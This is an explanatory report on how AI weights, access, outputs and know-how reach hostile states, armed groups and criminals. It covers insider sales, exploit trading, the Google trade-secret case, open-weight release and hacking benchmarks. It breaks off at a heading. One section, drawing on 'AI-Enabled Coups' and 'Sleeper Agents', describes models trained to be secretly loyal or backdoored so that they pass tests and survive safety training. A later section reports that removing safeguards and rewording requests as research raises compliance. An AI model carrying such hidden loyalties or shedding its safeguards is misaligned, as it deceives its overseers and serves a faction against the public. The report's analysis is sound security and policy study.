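# How Powerful AI Can Pass from Its Developer to Hostile Groups and Threaten States

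## What can be handed over, by whom and to whom

AI developers are the companies, laboratories and state bodies that train AI models. A developer can lose control over who uses its work by selling a model, publishing it, guarding it badly, or serving a customer who hides their identity. A handover is any event, intended by the developer or not, in which its AI or the use of it reaches another party. Most handovers are ordinary business, but they become a security matter when the recipient is a hostile actor, meaning a state service, armed group, criminal gang or individual that intends to harm a state or its people. The concern grows with proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders.

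A threat to a state means actual or potential harm to its defence, infrastructure, population or government. Software that helps an enemy find warships threatens defence, an attack that cuts off a region's electricity threatens infrastructure, an engineered disease threatens the population, and forged recordings of ministers released just before an election threaten the government. Using a chatbot to empty one pensioner's bank account is a crime but does not threaten the state, although thousands of such frauds coordinated from abroad might. A model that escapes its developer's control through its own actions is a separate problem.

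Most useful AI abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both peaceful and harmful ends, so developers cannot avoid the problem by building only harmless models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls AI "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is". A program that searches software for flaws helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them. Similarly, a parcel delivery drone may need little change to carry a bomb.

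### Weights and access

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection between two units is set by a number called a weight. In training, the developer's computers run vast quantities of text, images and other data through the network and adjust the weights whenever it makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a first stage of training that lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result is essentially a very large file of numbers.

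*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, estimated that the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) take up terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. Nearly all the expense is in making the weights, which according to RAND requires chips, data and the best training methods. Using them requires the computing power to run the model, which RAND then priced at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a description of the network's layout, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves.

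Most customers have access to a model without receiving the file. They use it through an app, or through a programming interface that lets other software send requests, while the model runs on the computers of its developer or a partner. Some developers also let customers train a model further for their own purposes without receiving it. A model is closed as long as its developer keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter.

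Possession of the weights determines who can monitor, withdraw and alter a model. A developer that runs its own service can inspect requests, close accounts and correct a fault for all users at once. Its customers can change the model only as far as the developer allows. Someone who has the weights can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't see how it is used, and retrain it at will, and nobody can recall it. Websites that host published models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user will find a copy stored elsewhere.

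Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop harmful use of a model. Only the training is built into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can undo it with more training. They can also run the model without the filters, and the developer's monitoring and bans apply only to its own service.

Even when a developer provides AI only as a service, it can cut off a user's access but cannot take back what the user has already made. The Free Press Journal's *Yemen Weapons Cell Tied To Houthis Used Claude AI* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned the accounts of a weapons workshop in Yemen. By then the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude.

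### The four things that can pass

Model weights, access to the model, outputs good enough to train a copy, and know-how can all pass from a developer to someone else. They differ in how much the recipient still has to get from other sources.

Access to a model requires the least from the recipient, who needs an internet connection and a way to pay. A recipient the developer would refuse to serve also needs a false identity or a reseller, a middleman who sells access to the model, often without the developer's consent. The developer supplies the chips and the staff who keep the model running. It also keeps its safeguards in place, so the recipient has to work around them.

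Someone who obtains a model's weights is free of the developer's safeguards but needs the hardware to run it. A model that takes up terabytes will not run on a laptop, so its holder must own or rent many specialised chips and have people who know how to operate them. A state can manage this easily, but a gang may have to rent the chips from a cloud company, whose staff might question what they are being used for.

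Even if a developer keeps its weights secure, others can gain some of its model's abilities by training a weaker model on its answers, which is called distillation. The recipient needs a weaker model to start from, which can be an open-weight one, as well as chips and engineers. The number of answers needed can be small. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps those behind catch up, but it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

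Know-how is the hardest of the four to define and locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to RAND's work on weights, defines it as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. It is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Some know-how is recorded in code and documents, and some is in the heads of staff. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation at a party.

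A training recipe is of little use to a group without chips, data and engineers, though such a group could sell it to someone better equipped. A recipient that has all three can use it to train successive generations of models, whereas a stolen set of weights is a single model that becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to techniques for improving a model after its main training as an exception. These are often cheap, so a few people could use them to strengthen a model that is already public.

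In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose separate measures for securing weights, guarding training secrets, limiting access and restricting open release. They think that once malicious actors have powerful weights or critical know-how, it becomes very hard to stop them from using either. This seems truer of weights than of know-how, because someone with the know-how must still obtain the chips for training, and Barnett and colleagues themselves think governments can intervene most effectively on chips.

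Software does not supply a rocket motor, a laboratory or a virus sample, so the importance of a handover depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with AI than with the other means they have. Researchers measure this in uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with an AI model and with, for example, the internet alone. In the case of the Yemeni workshop, Anthropic found that the group used Claude "in place of human software engineers", according to the Free Press Journal. It also found that the weapons makers in its report generally already had the hardware and the expertise to use it. They gained programming labour, which would have been far less useful to someone without a rocket.

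### Routes from the developer to the recipient

The developer's part in a handover can range from full consent to none. In a deliberate handover, the developer chooses to make the transfer, though it may not foresee what the recipient will do. In a careless one, it leaves something open that ordinary precautions would have closed. A deceived developer intends to serve someone other than the actual recipient. In a theft, the developer has not agreed to anything. The examples in the table are all invented.

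| The developer's part | Weights | Access | Outputs | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A start-up publishes its best model, and a militia's engineer downloads it the same evening. | A company sells subscriptions to a foreign ministry, which gives them to its spy service. | A laboratory publishes a million of its model's worked solutions, and a missile factory trains its own model on them. | A firm short of cash teaches its training methods to a foreign military institute. |
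| Careless | A technician copies the weights to a rented server and sets no password. | A demonstration page stays online after a project ends, and strangers go on using the model through it. | A log of customers' conversations with the model turns up in a search engine. | A researcher explains an unpublished method at a conference dinner. |
| Deceived | A sham university institute obtains the weights under a research licence. | A drone workshop buys an ordinary subscription in the name of an irrigation business. | Forty student accounts all belong to one state laboratory, which is collecting answers. | A false recruiter interviews engineers about their current work. |
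| Robbed | A foreign intelligence service breaks into the company's network and copies the file. | A gang steals a hospital's log-in and works at the hospital's expense. | Hackers take a customer's archive of answers and sell it as training material. | A burglar leaves with a laptop full of design notes. |

Some real cases fit more than one cell. An employee who sells the weights is stealing from the company, but is also a trusted insider who hands them over deliberately. A developer that never checks its customers may be deceived by one, but it has also been careless. The rows are most useful for prevention, because physical security doesn't stop a deliberate sale and background checks on customers don't stop theft. After a handover, the columns matter more, because the developer can cut off access but has no comparable way to take back weights, outputs or know-how.

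### Who receives it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the earlier RAND study's scale of five classes of attacker. The lowest class is roughly one person with some professional training, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is about 1,000 specialists who work for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The scale measures attackers' means to steal but not their aims. It is also of little use for judging who could take the other routes, since a group far too weak to break into a data centre can still download a published model or open an account.

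State services make up the top two classes. They have chips, staff, legal cover at home and patience, and they want intelligence, military advantage or the means of sabotage. These resources let a state use anything in the table, including know-how. People who work for states also use commercial products. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, described an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

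A state-sponsored armed group may receive weapons, parts and money but still lack programmers. Its aims are military and political, and it may control territory beyond the reach of foreign police. One example is the Yemeni case, in which the users were in territory controlled by Iran-backed Houthi rebels, according to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026). They tested a guided rocket, which failed, and did not field a working weapon.

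Criminal gangs want money. RAND's scale puts the best-known criminal hackers in the same middle category as well-resourced terrorist organisations, with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Their aims are very different, though. A gang usually doesn't want to bring down a government and has some reason to avoid its attention. It threatens a state when it attacks a hospital network or a power company, or when it sells what it has obtained to someone with other aims.

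Lone individuals have the fewest resources and may gain the most from AI relative to what they have. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would let people with little skill carry out attacks that had previously required a lot of it. Lone attackers may act out of grievance, ideology or curiosity, and they have no sponsor or business to protect. The need for materials and hands-on skill holds them back. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say how much material obstacles still constrain people who want biological or chemical weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

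Much of international arms control is designed for transfers in which at least one party is a government, but a handover from a private company to a gang or a lone customer involves no government.

### Where the concern came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, and they looked about five years ahead. (One of them, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, now runs Anthropic, whose model the Yemeni users chose.) They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out, and to make new kinds of attack possible. They also expected attacks to become more precise and harder to trace. They sorted the dangers into threats to digital, physical and political security, and included surveillance and propaganda in the political group.

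Brundage and colleagues had already made the argument about proliferation. They observed that software and scientific findings spread easily, although hardware can be expensive, and that other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, large companies and governments adopt a new method of finding software flaws to protect themselves, and a year or two later organised criminals use it for extortion. The remedies they wanted explored included risk assessments before publication and licences for access to a centrally held system, an idea similar to today's closed models.

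In 2018, AI spread mainly through papers and source code. As training grew more expensive, more of a model's value came to lie in the weights, and by 2024 RAND was treating their theft as a possible matter of national security. Governments had already called for a shared review of the evidence at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. This review became the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and attackers with links to states were using general-purpose AI in their operations, which was part of what the Oxford group had forecast. They still could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it, a question the Oxford group had also left open in 2018.

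## Deliberate transfer by sale, by insiders or to a political faction

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a sale of a frontier model's weights to a hostile actor. This is only weak evidence that no such sale has happened, because buyer and seller both want secrecy and the owner, who still has the original file, may not notice that it was copied. The closest documented parallel is the trade in hacking tools, which, like weights, are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. In one recent case, an executive had been selling his employer's tools for two and a half years before the company learned that any had leaked.

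### Motives

A company can sell its model, and so can a single employee with the right permissions. A failing start-up, for example, might sell its only valuable asset to a buyer it would rather not investigate. An employee's asking price depends on what that employee wants and bears little relation to what the model cost, so weights that took hundreds of millions of dollars to produce could be sold for the price of a house.

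Other people act out of belief. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the wartime atomic bomb, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union because he was a communist. An AI researcher might likewise decide that a rival country should have what one company is keeping to itself. A foreign intelligence service can also coerce an employee, for instance by threatening relatives who still live under its government. A developer's own government may order a transfer, and the staff who carry it out may consider it their duty. A developer's leaders may also give AI to a political faction in return for a share of the power the faction hopes to win.

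The motive affects what investigators can find. A seller has to be paid, and payment tends to leave behind contracts, transfers and expensive purchases. Someone who believes in the recipient's cause or acts under threat may receive no money, so this evidence may not exist.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, looks for flaws in widely used software and writes exploits, programs that use such flaws to break into devices. The most valuable exploits rely on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Trenchant sells only to the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, had been with Trenchant or its predecessors since at least 2016 and became general manager in October 2024.

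The journalist Kim Zetter reconstructs the sales from court papers in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor and approached Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits. They agreed on about $240,000 for the first exploit and signed a contract. The broker would pay in cryptocurrency. It would make further payments once it had confirmed that the exploit worked, and if Williams kept it working as the targeted software changed. Each later sale had its own contract. In one, Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Another, from December 2023, was worth $2 million, in line with a reward the broker had advertised that September.

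Operation Zero may never have known that John Taylor was Williams. The broker had already published what it would pay, and Williams approached it himself, so no intelligence officer had to select him, befriend him and exploit his weaknesses.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had a component of one of its products. It opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee it. The inquiry found no breach of the company's secure network, apart from a former employee who had broken the rules on connecting a device to the internet. The company also fired a subordinate of Williams whom it suspected of leaking exploits, and who denies it. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another exploit for $500,000, and shortly afterwards he spoke to FBI agents about the thefts. He confessed that August, when the agents showed him their evidence.

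According to the Department of Justice's press release of 24 February 2026, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, admitted taking eight exploit components over three years, and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, in a publication of the same title, puts the contracts at up to $4 million and the amount he received at $1.3 million.

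Both the government and Williams put his employer's loss at $35 million, but that figure is uncertain because it began as Williams's own guess, in an FBI interview, at the value of just two of the tools. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that the court later set restitution to Trenchant and L3Harris at $10 million, on top of $1.3 million it had already ordered. It also reports that Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts, so high pay evidently did not prevent them. Prosecutors attributed the thefts to a taste for luxury, while his family and lawyer cited depression and money troubles.

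His lawyer also argued that the exploits were commercial products rather than classified government tools, that Williams had picked those he thought least likely to do harm, and that nobody had shown he knew or intended that they would reach a foreign government. Even if all of this is true, it would have made little practical difference. US officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had found a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he later sold the Russians at least one more tool. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors accuse neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing. The companies were the victims of an insider, and guarding model weights against a developer's own staff is likewise a large part of preventing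 their theft.

### The Coruna exploit kit

Coruna is a set of 23 iPhone exploits that researchers could trace, at least in outline, from one user to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a professionally built kit with notes in native English. The kit combines the exploits into five complete chains, each of which can take over a phone when its owner visits a malicious web page. The chains cover iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

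In February 2025, Google's researchers captured parts of the kit that a customer of a spyware company was using. They name neither the company nor the customer. That summer they found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in a particular area. They attribute that campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China was running the whole kit on a large number of fake Chinese financial websites. The group had set it to attack any vulnerable iPhone that visited the sites, regardless of location, and had added its own software for stealing cryptocurrency.

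In less than a year, researchers had seen the kit used for narrow surveillance, wartime espionage and indiscriminate theft, each by a different user. They don't know how it passed between the three users (The Hacker News, 2026), though Google infers a market in second-hand exploits. The users may have obtained the kit in a different order from the one in which researchers saw them use it.

Coruna's origin is also uncertain, and its reported link to Trenchant is unproved. Two anonymous former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant developed at least part of the kit, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier notes in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). The suggestion that Williams sold it to Russia remains speculation. A co-founder of the phone security firm iVerify called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according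 to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) compared Coruna's code with code from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it disclosed in 2023 that targeted iPhones, including those of its own staff. Kaspersky concluded that the same author wrote the exploits that both use to attack the core of the phone's operating system, but it doesn't identify that author. Russian officials had blamed the US National Security Agency for Triangulation, but a Russian accusation against an American agency is weak evidence that the agency was responsible.

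### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

An exploit loses value when the software's maker fixes the flaw behind it, which is why the Russian broker paid Williams for upkeep. But the Coruna kit stayed useful long after such a fix, which complicates the usual conclusion that stolen exploits lose their value over time while stolen weights do not. In January 2024 Apple closed one of the flaws through which the kit enters a phone, more than a year before Google first saw any of the kit in use. Every user that Google observed was attacking phones whose owners had not installed the update. In November 2026 *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) described a criminal operation that was still spreading Coruna and newer kits through online advertisements, with more than 480 web domains and targets in over 47 countries. A minister whose staff keep the phone up to date is safe from Coruna, but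 enough other phones lack the update that criminals were still using the kit nearly three years after the fix.

A developer can't send such a fix to a stolen copy of its model, but public models do catch up with the copy. Buyers then have little reason to pay for it, so the price of stolen weights should fall quickly. The danger may not fall with the price, because a model that could help someone sabotage a power grid last year can still do so after better models have appeared, unless the grid's operators have improved their defences.

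Coruna, however, runs on ordinary web servers, which any gang of swindlers can afford, whereas a terabyte-sized model needs many specialised chips. Model weights would therefore probably spread from spies to petty criminals more slowly than Coruna did, or in a different way. A broker that owned enough chips could keep the weights to itself and sell access to many customers. This would be profitable for the broker, and the customers would not need chips of their own.

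A buyer of weights would also depend less on the insider than a buyer of exploits does. An exploit needs continual repair, so Operation Zero had reason to stay in touch with John Taylor, and each new contact gave investigators another chance to catch them. Weights keep working without the seller's help. The buyer might still want help with the software that runs the model efficiently, or want the next model, but could manage without either.

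An illicit sale of model weights could stay hidden for longer than the sale of an exploit. Researchers discovered Coruna because it runs on its victims' phones, where they could capture and analyse it. A stolen model runs in its holder's data centre, and its victims see only its output, such as a well-written fraudulent email or a new piece of malicious code, from which it would be hard to tell which model had produced it. This is another reason not to take much comfort from the lack of known cases.

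### Linwei Ding and Google's know-how

The best-known insider case at an AI company involved know-how and had a mixed result. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account. The files covered the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to make thousands of processors work together as one supercomputer for training and running AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* As far as the charges show, he took no model weights. Someone with all the files would have known more about how to build a data centre for AI, but would still have had to build it.

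Ding's plans were commercial. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts the prosecution's case that a young Chinese technology company offered to make him chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded a company in China to develop systems for training large models. A document he circulated for his company mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and the need to "replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for technical talent. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google to make him appear to be at work.

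In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. His lawyers had told the jury that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 20 August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage counts failed because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge, who called the thefts systematic and brazen, sentenced him to one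 day short of a year in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes the targets as his business network and reports that he is appealing his conviction.

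Williams received a sentence more than seven times as long as Ding's for the same basic offence, theft of trade secrets. But Williams had signed contracts, taken payment and delivered the secrets to a broker that served the Russian state. The court record establishes that Ding took the files, but not whether they ever reached anyone else. Prosecutors will often face this difficulty with AI insiders, because an engineer can copy material before looking for a use for it and may have no foreign recipient in mind at the time.

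### Leaders who arm a faction

Williams and Ding acted against their employers, but a developer's own leaders could also misuse its AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group of company leaders, senior officials or both seize control of a state, even an established democracy. This counts as a handover when AI that the developer built for the public or for lawful government comes to serve such a faction.

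They start from the premise that a coup has always needed many helpers. People have to occupy the ministries, guard the prisoners and keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would no longer need their consent. A head of government could then replace staff who are loyal to the law with AI that is loyal to one person. This could happen openly, since each replacement could pass for modernisation.

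A company's leaders might instead train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in tests and daily use but serve them at a critical moment. An army or a ministry would then buy the model in good faith and use it. Davidson and colleagues add that if AI does most of the work of developing new AI, only a few people need to know about the secret loyalty, and the model could pass it on to its successors.

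The third possibility is that a few people have exclusive access to a developer's most capable model, which might be far ahead of anything its rivals or the government has. Running very many copies unmonitored would give them the equivalent of a large private staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers. They could use the model to gain influence gradually until they were strong enough to take over, or lend it to politicians who wanted to do the same.

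One objection is that replacing soldiers takes machines as well as software. A country would need years to build and deploy enough robots or autonomous weapons to hold down its own population, and legislators, suppliers and generals would see it happening. This objection weakens the robot-army scenario more than the other two. Plotters with exclusive access could try to split the army or discredit its commanders with far less hardware.

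Competition is a second obstacle. Several companies have models of roughly similar ability, so a faction at any one of them could expect opponents with comparable tools. Davidson and colleagues worry that once AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might quickly grow into a large one. The exclusive-access argument depends mainly on whether that would happen. A secret loyalty doesn't depend on a lead in the same way, but it does require sales to the right customers.

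Sceptics can also doubt that such a loyalty would stay secret or survive, since many people work on a leading model, testers probe it, and later training might erase it. Experiments give some support to the worry that it would survive, though. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared and badly after it, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Such a crude trigger is still far from a lasting political allegiance that could guide a model through situations its makers had not foreseen.

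*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes rules that forbid models to help with a seizure of power, audits for hidden loyalties, and several independent suppliers for critical government systems. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several parties, so that no small group has sole access. This is in tension with preventing proliferation, because every additional holder is another organisation from which an insider like Williams could sell the technology. Giving courts, legislatures and rival agencies supervised access would spread the capability with much less risk than giving them copies of the weights. It would still rely on the developer to provide everyone with the same model, which a secretive leadership might not do.

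### Governments that compel, and governments that pass it on

A state could use legal or economic pressure instead of bribery to obtain a model from a developer within its borders. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies accept and prioritise government contracts for national defence. Neither law mentions model weights, and lawyers disagree about how broadly each could be applied. Even without legal compulsion, a company may agree to a government's request because it depends on the state for licences, electricity, chips or contracts.

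China already has a narrower rule, covering security flaws, that shows how compulsion can become routine. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The stated purpose is security, and a ministry does need such reports to coordinate repairs, but they also give the state early notice of flaws that its own hackers could use. A duty to submit new AI models for inspection could likewise serve both security and state hacking in any country that adopted one.

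To the developer, complying with an order of this kind may look like ordinary obedience to the law. A navy that obtains a model from a company in its own country is a customer there, even if the country across the strait regards it as a hostile actor. The developer's staff may not know what the model is for, and secrecy rules may forbid those who do know to tell anyone. Foreign governments can therefore infer little about what a state could do with a company's models from the good character of the company's founders or the care it takes over its private customers.

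A state that has a model, however it got it, can pass it to the armed groups it sponsors. No such transfer of a frontier model is publicly known, but states have long given these groups rockets, drones and training, and could supply AI too. The sponsor would have to decide how much access to give. If it handed over the weights, it would also have to provide the means to run them, probably in territory that an enemy bombs, and a captured server might reveal where the model came from.

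A cautious sponsor would probably keep the model on its own computers. It could give trusted members of the group access over the internet, or have its own engineers use the model and send only the results, such as finished guidance software or a list of weak points in a port's computer systems. Sending only results requires the least of the group and leaves the fewest traces. Measures to stop the spread of weights would not affect this arrangement, because the weights never leave the sponsor.

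The members of the Yemeni weapons workshop used a commercial American model even though Iran sponsors the Houthis, so the case fits none of these patterns. Iran may have had no model as good to offer them, or they may have found it easier to subscribe to the American model than to ask Iran for one. If the second explanation is right, state sponsors will matter more as developers get better at blocking such groups from their models.

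Finally, an insider's sale can be hard to tell apart from government policy. In 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the government denied involvement. Historians still argue about how much its officials knew. A government that wanted to arm an ally with AI could arrange for an engineer to take the blame, and a government whose engineer really had acted alone would struggle to prove it.

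## Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives them to everyone at once, including people who would otherwise have had to bribe an insider or find a broker. Developers usually do this lawfully and for ordinary reasons. Nvidia publishes models to help sell its chips, and Alibaba does so to bring customers to its cloud service, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. The article cites the analyst firm RedMonk, which found that nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 come from China, where a state fund supports their developers.

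### What the developer gives up

If the weapons workshop in Yemen had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have seen no requests and had no account to close. A developer also can't correct a copy that someone has already downloaded. If researchers discover a year after release that a model is good at something dangerous, the developer can publish a safer successor, but anyone who has the old version can keep using it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when a model has dangerous abilities.

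Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but undoing that training in a published model costs a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make. People who undo it often publish the altered model, so others can use it without any special skill. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

The largest open models need so much hardware that most users depend on a hosting company, which could watch for misuse. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one configuration Mozilla lists for running it needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. However, a host in a country with lax enforcement could offer a model stripped of its safeguards to anyone with an account.

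Developers can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the case of ChatBIT suggests that this does little to stop a foreign army. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They had built it on an early version of Llama, a model that Meta had published on terms that excluded military use. Reuters reported the work that November. Meta called the use unauthorised and the model outdated, but it had no practical way to stop the use. The researchers' paper did not prove that any army unit had used ChatBIT. Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

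### How readily models help with terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. It listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The testers sent each request once, in writing, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. They worded requests with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as if from a researcher. To judge uplift, they compared the answers with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time.

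Almost a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave meaningful uplift. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned of the danger and then answered in full. When the testers changed the stated purpose from a harmful one to research but kept the technical content the same, the models fulfilled 42% of requests, up from 17%. The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but fulfilled roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations.

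Whether a model was open or closed did not predict how safe it was. The two ranked safest were Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. However, two other open models in the sample, from which outsiders had removed the safety training, fulfilled 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3's good score therefore applies only to the version its developer published, which a hostile user can alter.

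Tech Against Terrorism treats its figures as a lower bound, since a real user would try again after a refusal. That is reasonable for measuring how readily the models help, but the figures are weaker evidence about attacks, because a person who gets a useful answer may still lack the materials or the nerve to act on it. The overall average also depends on the choice of models and topics, and the pilot covered only about a sixth of the list.

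### The AI Security Institute's study

The harm that a model willing to help with anything can do is limited by its abilities. The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's July study measured this gap for hacking, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which may have been the most capable open model when it was released. The Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) published GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

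One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for technically minded people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

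The other part tested whether a model could carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI's experts built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

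AISI then found the closed model whose results were closest and compared the two models' release dates. The costs below use the developers' advertised prices. For the short tasks, the costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap | Cost, open against closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 per task |
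| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months | $1.19 against $85 per run |

AISI estimated from these results that the gap was 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a model that was already seven months old and had not been among the best at hacking when it was released.

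An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, but if every run stalls early, the attack still fails. The low price matters more for the short tasks, where an attacker can set a model to work on thousands of programs and needs only a few successes. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its real costs may have differed from the advertised ones.

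The study has other limits, most of which AISI acknowledges. Its simulated networks have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI has fewer of these networks than short tasks, so it gives their results less weight, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The gap in hacking may also differ from the gap in other fields, such as biology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but judged its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released two months before Opus 4.6.

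### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

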